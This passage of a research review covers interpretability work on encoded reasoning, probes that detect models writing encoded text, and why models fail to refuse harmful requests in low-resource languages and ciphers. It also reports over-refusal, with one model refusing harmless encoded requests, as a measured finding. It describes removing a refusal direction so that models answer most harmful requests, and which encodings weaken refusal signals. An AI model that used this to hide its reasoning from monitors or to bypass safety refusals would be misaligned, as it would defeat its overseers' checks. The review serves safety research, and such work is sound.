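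### Reconstructing the reasoning

Fang and Marks also tried to recover whole passages without using their knowledge of the code. They listed the top token at each position, dropped repeated words, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn the list into a readable paragraph. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the paragraph with the true reasoning and scored their similarity from 0 to 10.

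Paragraphs reconstructed from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the readouts over layers 54 to 62 added little, but keeping only the confident tokens from layer 58 improved the scores significantly. The reconstructions generally followed the reasoning steps, although some contained errors.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where the 2009 US secretary of state was born. Its reasoning named Hillary Clinton, but "Cond" appeared several times in the readouts, and the reconstruction began with Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush. It later switched to Clinton and ended with the correct capital, Springfield. Rice held the office until January 2009, so the model may have represented her as a possible match, or the lens may have been wrong.

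The small Llama model also added details. Its paragraph about Sally Ride included her year of birth, which wasn't in the reasoning, and gave her birthplace as Sacramento. All 50 questions have the same form and most concern famous people, so a model that recognizes the question can guess much of the reasoning. The researchers compared their scores with scores for reasoning from unrelated questions, which controls for the shared form but not for this guessing. Asking the small model to write the reasoning from the question alone would be a stricter baseline.

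The training method may also have made the reasoning easier to recover. The training examples were letter-by-letter conversions of the model's own English reasoning, and the fine-tuning made only low-rank changes to the weights, which limits how much training can reorganize the model. The easiest solution may have been to keep reasoning as before and add an encoding step near the output. Fang and Marks acknowledge this and expect that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning could be more complex and less closely aligned with English.

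### Words encoded with a table in the prompt

*CryptoX* includes a layer-by-layer analysis of models given encoded text as input, without special training. Shi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the prompt's last token in several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Like Wendler and colleagues, they summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a word. They did this separately for the decoded words and for the answer options and their text.

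The decoded words peaked at earlier layers than the answers did. The answers peaked again near the last layer, close to a peak in the decoded words. The researchers conclude that the models first decode the text, then answer, and finally combine the results.

The table shows how accurately three of the models answered multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25 per cent.

| Model | No words encoded | Three words | Five words |
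|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72% | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 38% | 30% |

With five encoded words, the smallest model did barely better than guessing. Even if its middle layers recovered some of the words, it could rarely use them to find the answer.

The readouts may also overstate how much the models decoded. The token "wa" counts towards "water", for example, but begins many other words. Most of the question could still be in plain English, so a model might favour "water" in a question about rivers without decoding anything. If the model was about to begin its response by writing out the decoded question, those words would also become more probable because it was preparing to output them. A better test would change only the code for "water", replacing it with the code for an unrelated word such as "piano". If the model had used the table, "piano"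 should then appear in the readouts instead of "water".

Shi and colleagues also counted neurons that responded strongly to the Morse table or to the encoded words. Both counts rose in the first layers. The count for the encoded words then declined, while the count for the table rose further before falling. The count for the table rose before the decoded words appeared in the readouts, which fits the idea that the model uses the table first. But this is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't switch off any of these neurons.

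### Ciphers without a key

Models perform much worse when they have neither seen the mapping before nor received it in the prompt. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) created ciphers for ten languages by swapping letters within each language's alphabet, vowels for vowels and consonants for consonants. The Spanish "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") becomes "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó".

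Researchers studying how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt had to check that a model couldn't just undo the cipher. They tested GPT-5.1 on 150 enciphered texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They asked it to guess the language, work out the method, decipher the text and translate it into English, but didn't give it the key.

GPT-5.1 failed at nearly every step. It consistently guessed that the underlying language was English, except when it was Polish, which it often identified correctly. Whether or not it identified the language correctly, its deciphered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original.

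The English translations were better when the prompt included example translations and a list of word meanings. They averaged 36 on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, compared with 61 for translations of the unciphered text. But the model scored higher, at 42, with the same help and no instruction to decipher, so it was apparently relying on the word list. Without that help, it scored 23.

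This limit applies to one model under one set of conditions. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that models might succeed with special training, more ciphertext or a different setup, and stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.1.

The transformer architecture doesn't seem to prevent models from solving ciphers. *ALICE* (2025) describes a small transformer that solves English substitution ciphers in a single pass after training on that task alone. Its intermediate layers seem to use letter frequencies first and the structure of words later. In *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023), a probe on another specially trained model recovered the cipher's key almost perfectly by the end of a text. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that a transformer can learn a key from matching encoded and plain letters in its prompt, then decode letters that weren't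 among the examples. The training of general-purpose models may have done little to reward this skill.

### A shared signal across encodings

A model might represent a text's meaning and, separately, the fact that the text is encoded. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a signal of encoding in eight open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine ways of encoding a message. Some, such as hexadecimal and a Caesar cipher, produce visibly strange text. Others hide the message in ordinary prose, for example in the first letters of lines or the lengths of words. Base64 and ROT13 were not among the nine.

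For each encoding $s$, they averaged the final-layer states while the model wrote encoded text and subtracted the average for ordinary text:

$$v_s = \bar{h}^{+}_s - \bar{h}^{-}_s$$

The nine directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64. Random directions in the Qwen model's 3,584-dimensional state space would have similarities close to zero. The directions for different encodings therefore partly overlap, but a large part of each is specific to its encoding.

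The researchers then trained a probe on eight encodings and tested it on the ninth. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random encoded example higher than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the nine encodings, the AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 in every model. The lowest single result was 0.762, for Mistral-7B on messages hidden by paraphrasing a story. For Qwen2.5-7B, simple features of the text, such as its length and share of digits, gave only 0.816, so odd-looking output doesn't explain the whole result. The signal appeared in the early layers and levelled off by the last third of the network.

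It is less clear what the signal represents. When the same Qwen model read the finished responses instead of writing them, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.903. Revankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the process of encoding. But while writing, the model's context also includes the request to encode something, which a pass over the response alone would leave out, so the probe may partly detect that request. The probe also responded when models explained an encoding or wrote under an unusual constraint, though the researchers tried only five examples of each. It didn't respond to any of 300 mathematics problems, so it isn't just detecting difficult work.

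Steering along the shared direction made the encoding 30 per cent less accurate without harming ordinary responses. This suggests that the direction plays a causal part in writing encoded text, but it isn't evidence that a model recognizes encoded text as it reads or recovers its meaning.

### Base64 and hexadecimal

Current models can decode short Base64 and hexadecimal messages very reliably. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this as a control in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, a study of hidden messages. They gave three models the encoding rule and texts containing a literal Base64 or hexadecimal string, then asked for the message.

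| Model | Base64 | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 of 87 | 53 of 56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87 of 87 | 55 of 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 of 87 | 55 of 56 |

These are the smaller, cheaper models from three leading companies, so the ability isn't limited to the largest systems. But the messages were short phrases, and a model that decodes most of a common phrase can guess the rest. Random strings of letters would test whether a model can decode without guessing.

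Tailor and colleagues measured only the output, and the weights of all three models are private. The studies with evidence from inside a model used other encodings or asked a different question:

| Encoding | Evidence from inside a model | Evidence from output |
|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | English readouts and concept similarity by layer, while a fine-tuned model writes | 72% of answers correct |
| Morse and emoji codes | decoded words and answers by layer, at the end of the prompt | accuracy falls as more words are encoded |
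| Invented letter ciphers | only in models trained for the task | GPT-5.1 fails without the key |
| Hexadecimal | only a signal that the model is writing encoded text | nearly all short messages recovered |
| Base64 | none on whether the meaning is recovered | nearly all short messages recovered |

None of these experiments follows an encoded word from its own position in the prompt through the layers of an ordinary chat model, as researchers have done for misspelled and re-split words. The method that Mehta and colleagues used for split words could do this. A researcher could take the hidden state at the end of "d2VhdGhlcg==", insert it at a placeholder in a second prompt, and check at which layer, if any, the model starts to write "weather" there. Repeating the test with the Base64 for a random string would show whether the model had decoded the text or only memorized a common encoding.

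## Harmful requests: recognition and refusal in other languages and encodings

Chat models often answer harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba or Khmer that they would refuse in English. A model might not understand the request, might understand it but not recognize it as harmful, or might recognize the harm but not refuse. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that doesn't recognize harm in a language needs more training on that language, while one that recognizes harm but doesn't refuse may only need its existing harm signal to trigger refusal more strongly.

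For translated requests, the evidence mostly suggests that models recognize the harm too weakly to trigger refusal, except perhaps in languages with very little training text, where they may not recognize it at all. Researchers haven't yet settled the question for requests in ciphers and other encodings.

### Two directions in the hidden states

Arditi and others (2024) found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden-state space. Researchers calculate such a direction by subtracting one average hidden state from another, so the result depends on which requests they compare and at which token they read the states.

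A chat prompt doesn't end with the user's last word. The software adds a few fixed markers to show that the user has finished and the model should answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took one direction from the last token of the user's text and another from the last marker:

$$v_{\text{harm}}=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}},\qquad v_{\text{refuse}}=\bar{x}_{\text{refused}}-\bar{x}_{\text{accepted}}$$

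The researchers computed the harmfulness direction $v_{\text{harm}}$ by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the refusal direction $v_{\text{refuse}}$ by comparing requests the model refused with those it accepted. Since models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, both comparisons divide the requests in nearly the same way. To separate the two directions, the researchers looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

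At the end of the user's text, the model's states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the states of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had −0.14.

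Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along the harmfulness and refusal directions, because a low cosine between them doesn't show that they do different things. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced up to 94 per cent refusals and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

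They then changed the task so that recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Change to the hidden states | Harmless request on its own | Harmless request followed by the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | model helps | "No" |
| Add harmfulness direction | model often refuses | moves towards "Certainly" |
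| Add refusal direction | model refuses | mostly stays at "No" |

The harmfulness direction made the models refuse in one task and answer "Yes" in the other, so it can't just be making negative words more likely. This is good evidence that it affects how the model classifies the request. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because the model may still have classified the request as harmless, as the researchers conclude, or the direction may have made "No" more likely regardless.

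Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and the models' harmfulness scores barely changed. But models sometimes fail to recognize harm in the requests they accept, even in English. A classifier based on the states at the end of the user's text identified 94 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59 per cent of those that Llama 3 had accepted and 55 per cent for Qwen2. The newer models may well have accepted many of these requests because they didn't recognize the harm. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

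### Refusal in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that each of three chat models didn't refuse in four of the languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
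| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The researchers estimated a refusal direction from English requests and removed it from the hidden states while the models read and answered requests in the other languages. Refusals fell sharply in every language. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. With one of these removed, the models usually answered around 90 per cent or more of the harmful requests in the other languages. Gemma already answered 57 per cent of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the English direction raised this to 87 per cent.

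Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model usually refuses harmful requests. They also found that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. This fits the evidence for shared concepts from patching and steering, and extends it from simple words to the decision whether to refuse.

But the researchers report that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, and they attribute the missed refusals to this. On their account, the direction that produces refusals in English can also produce them in Korean, but harmful Korean requests don't always activate it.

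The researchers' method may also make the directions look more universal than they are. Before estimating a direction, they left out the harmful requests in each language that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, so the directions reflect cases in which recognition and refusal both worked.

### Harm detected but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute that weak recognition is the main problem. They extended the same set of requests to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1 per cent of the text. The six low-resource languages, which are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each make up less than 0.1 per cent.

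| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Their refusals therefore still depended partly on whether a request was harmful, even though the models failed to refuse more than half of the harmful ones.

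The researchers estimated a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scored each request in the other languages by how far its hidden state lay along that direction. These scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several in which the models rarely refused.

A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones if all the scores are lower. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the scores in Khmer are 5 and −3, the gap is still 8, but the model refuses neither group. Aziz and colleagues found a downward shift like this in all three models. When they added the direction back, refusals in low-resource languages increased, but reaching the highest refusal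 rate took a larger addition than in high-resource languages.

The AUC covers every harmful request in a language, both refused and answered. A simple calculation suggests that recognition of the refused requests alone can't explain a high AUC. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of the harmful requests and the AUC is 0.85. Even if every refused request scored above every harmless one, the answered requests would need an AUC of about 0.79, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.79 is about 0.85. The model must therefore have distinguished many of the requests it answered from harmless ones.

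The direction may not measure harm itself. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject and style. A direction that responded to crime as a topic would separate them too. A better test would use harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones. The direction clearly affects refusal, however, since removing it from the high-resource languages cut refusals to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 per cent in the other two models.

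The names of these directions are also confusing. Aziz and colleagues' "harmfulness direction" is built in almost the same way as Wang and colleagues' "refusal direction". Both compare the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, at or near the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the states there mostly reflect whether the model will refuse, so the signal that Aziz and colleagues found may be a weak tendency to refuse as much as a judgement about harm. Either way, information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones reaches the end of the prompt without producing a refusal.

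If the main problem is a shifted score, moving the threshold should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the direction when the classifier judged a request harmful and removed it otherwise. This raised the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 percentage points, from about 34 in the unmodified models, going by the averages above. CAST, an existing steering method, reached 33.6 points.

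This is a real improvement. In a separate test, one or two examples of each kind were often enough to set a much better threshold. But the method still misses many requests, and the models answered some harmful ones even after the researchers added the direction. The researchers acknowledge that weak separation remains a problem in some cases. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which show that the models usually represent some information about harm, but not that they represent it as well as they do in English.

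### Detection and refusal in a mixture-of-experts model

Kompella and Mahajan used a stricter comparison in Sarvam-30B, the model in which a language probe became much less accurate in the middle layers. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so subject matter is less likely to explain the difference, and translated both into five Indian languages.

At layer 11 of 18, the harm directions for any two Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for English and an Indian language. The model therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in much the same way in all six languages. But the average harmful and harmless states were 37.4 apart in English and 22 to 25 apart in the Indian languages. Like the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found, this suggests that the same signal is weaker in those languages.

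Kompella and Mahajan then compared the harm direction with how the hidden states changed when the model refused instead of answering. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. The change associated with refusal was small in the early layers and by far the largest in the last one. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle of the network and produces the refusal later, in a different direction.

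The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, since random directions would also be nearly at right angles and these two came from different positions in the text, but the interventions are more informative. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely at the next few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Adding it again for every token the model wrote made the model refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13 per cent for a random direction. With the harm direction added this way, the model refused only 4 per cent of the harmless requests.

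Another experiment gives perhaps the best evidence that the model recognises harmful requests but fails to act on that recognition. The researchers found that attention in the last layer worked against refusal. When they halved its output, the model refused 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless ones. They made the same change for every request, and it added no information about harm. If it mostly affects harmful requests, the model must already have represented some difference between them and harmless ones.

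One possible cause is how the model routes tokens to its experts. The researchers listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The average Jaccard similarity between the lists for English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at the last layer, about what chance would give. Some loss of overlap would be expected for any subject, because the last layers have to produce text in a particular language. But experts related to the category of harm still overlapped about three times as much as chance would give, so the difference in output language may not explain all of the loss.

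Sarvam is unusual because it writes out its reasoning before answering, mostly in Latin letters even when the request is in an Indian language. So its refusals may depend on this English-like text as well as on how it first processes the request. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28 per cent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. It showed a similar drop in the overlap between experts, but the researchers used a version that doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't check the generation results on it.

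### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only language in Wang and colleagues' study with clearly limited resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, applied their method to Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages: Belarusian, closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic.

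| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Not refused after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The refusal direction for Belarusian was nearly parallel to the one for English, and removing either greatly reduced refusals in both languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions differed more from the English one, and removing them had much less effect. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, for example, the model still refused 94 per cent of the harmful requests in English.

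To allow for languages in which the model already answers most requests, Ivanova divided the increase in the share answered by the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

The value was zero or negative when she removed the Bashkir direction from Bashkir requests or the Tajik direction from Tajik requests. She concludes that these directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but her figures for Tajik don't fully support this. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 0.25 to 0.72, a value of about 0.63.

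The method may explain some of the weakness. It selects the layer and position where removing the direction reduces refusals most, but a model that answers about 90 per cent of harmful requests has few refusals to reduce, so the selection could be close to random. If Ivanova also left out the requests that the model was unlikely to refuse, as Wang and colleagues did, she would have had few examples left for estimating the direction. The method didn't find a usable harmfulness signal for Bashkir or Tajik, but one may still exist.

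The Silhouette scores appear to contradict Aziz and colleagues' results, but they measure something different. For each state, the score compares the average distance to its own group, $a$, with the average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a state is on average 10 away from its own group and 10.5 from the other, the score is only 0.05. But as with the language probes, a small difference can be enough for a classifier if it is consistent. Yoruba scores only 0.085 here, yet Aziz and colleagues could distinguish harmful requests in Yoruba well above chance, though in smaller models. Scoring the Bashkir and Tajik requests along the English direction and calculating the AUC would show whether the two studies really disagree.

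Adding the English direction roughly halved the share of Bashkir and Tajik requests that the model answered. So the later layers can produce refusals in these languages when they get a strong enough signal. But the added direction might also have made the model refuse harmless requests, so this result doesn't show that the model recognized the harm.

The model may also not understand Bashkir or Tajik well. The measure counts any response that isn't a refusal, including a confused or useless one. The requests were machine translations that Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so some errors may remain. Asking the model to translate the requests into English first would help separate poor understanding from poor recognition of harm.

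The studies suggest that the mechanism for recognizing and refusing harmful requests weakens gradually across languages. In some, such as Belarusian, it is nearly the same as in English. In others, such as Swahili and Khmer, models usually retain a weaker but usable signal that a request is harmful, and many failures happen because this signal doesn't trigger refusal. In Bashkir and Tajik, it isn't clear whether models have much of a signal to use.

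### Why encoded requests need harmless controls

Tests of encoded requests usually report how many harmful ones a model refuses. But a high refusal rate could mean that the model recognized the harm or that it refused everything in that encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by encoding harmless requests on the same themes as well. They call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap:

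$$\text{harm gap}=r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The main encoding replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look almost the same. Each model received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
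| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 0.81 | 91% / 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 0.79 | 93% / 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 0.37 | 91% / 63% | 0.28 |

Llama refused encoded requests whether or not they were harmful. This makes it look like the safest of the four models when only harmful requests are counted, though all four look safe by that measure. In low-resource languages, models had the opposite problem and answered too many harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

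The models could usually restate the encoded text, so they hadn't simply failed to read it. But Zhang and colleagues also counted responses as refusals when they only repeated the request or were irrelevant. Two other models checked a sample and classified about 63 and 49 per cent of the recorded refusals as responses of this kind. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the harm gaps for this encoding, but many of the recorded refusals may have been confused responses rather than deliberate refusals.

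The change is partly due to a sentence before the encoded requests that announced the encoding. When the researchers put that sentence before requests in ordinary letters, Llama's harm gap fell from 0.83 to 0.16, while Qwen's barely changed. For Llama, the change therefore seems to come mostly from the announcement. Without this test, the whole change would have looked like an effect of the characters.

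The results also don't apply to encodings in general. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59 per cent of harmful requests and 41 per cent of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18. Qwen's gap was 0.77, nearly as large as in plain text. Mistral couldn't read these letters and refused everything, so its refusals can't be used to judge whether it recognizes harm.

Safety training helped with encoded text about as much as with plain text. Between the first and last of the three released versions of Tülu 3, each from a different stage of training, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with the look-alike letters. It therefore stayed about 0.35 lower for the encoded text. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell slightly, from 99 to 94 per cent, so the improvement does not show in the usual measure.

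### What happens to the harm signal under encoding

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Llama and the other models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the requests were encoded. They estimated a harm direction from the plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones. This direction separated harmful from harmless encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models, which at first looked like strong evidence that the models recognized harmful requests without refusing them.

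The researchers later withdrew this result. They had used the same requests in both steps, so the probe could succeed by matching each encoded request to its own plain version without detecting harm. When they tested it on requests it hadn't seen, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than for unseen requests in plain text. The length of the plain requests alone gave an AUC of 0.65. The lower AUC for encoded requests suggests a weaker signal, but with only 100 requests of each kind, the researchers don't claim to know whether the models lost information about harm or just didn't use it.

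Researchers can easily make this mistake when they compare two versions of the same text. Aziz and colleagues set aside separate requests for testing, so it is less likely to affect their results for translations.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found that encoding requests with a letter-substitution cipher weakened a signal related to refusal. The models learned the cipher from examples in the prompt. Each model received 120 requests, which concerned topics politically sensitive in China for Qwen3-8B and were harmful for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Frank measured how far the hidden states lay along a direction that separates sensitive from ordinary requests in plain text. Encoding lowered the highest score by 66 per cent in Qwen, 70 per cent in Gemma and 88 per cent in Phi. The models mostly treated the encoded requests as puzzles to decode and didn't refuse them.

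The models may still represent harm and political sensitivity despite these falls. In Qwen, sensitive requests scored 142 in plain text and 49 when encoded, while ordinary requests in plain text scored 111. If the cipher had only hidden the sensitive content, we would expect a score near 111. The much lower score suggests that the encoding itself moves the states along this direction, as a change of language does. Harmless requests in the same cipher might score even lower, which would mean the model still separates the two groups. The comparison used harmless requests in plain text, so it can't rule this out.

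Frank's other experiments give better evidence that the signal fails early. In each model, he had identified an attention head partway through the network that helps trigger refusal. Under the cipher, swapping this head's output between prompts had much less effect on the signal. In Phi, copying the head's output from the plain version of a request into the encoded one led to 58 refusals out of 120, compared with none under the cipher alone. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal once they received the missing signal. But a program counted these refusals, and nobody checked them by hand. The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen, which refused only nine of the plain requests by this count.

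In Phi, the score rose above that of ordinary requests in later layers, after the head had acted. The model might have worked out the request's meaning too late to refuse it, which would be an important difference from plain text. Frank points out that the rise could also come from processing a cipher, whatever the text means. Testing encoded harmless requests would again help tell these explanations apart, since their scores should stay lower if the rise reflects harm.

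There is much less evidence on other encodings. In a pilot with eight political requests, Frank found similar weakening in Qwen3-8B for Base64 and for a substitution using Chinese characters. The pilot is too small to show that failures across encodings have the same cause, particularly since Zhang and colleagues found large differences between just two encodings.

A convincing test would encode harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects and check that the model can decode both. It would then strengthen the signal along a direction estimated from different, unencoded requests, and test whether this makes the model refuse the harmful requests but not the harmless ones.
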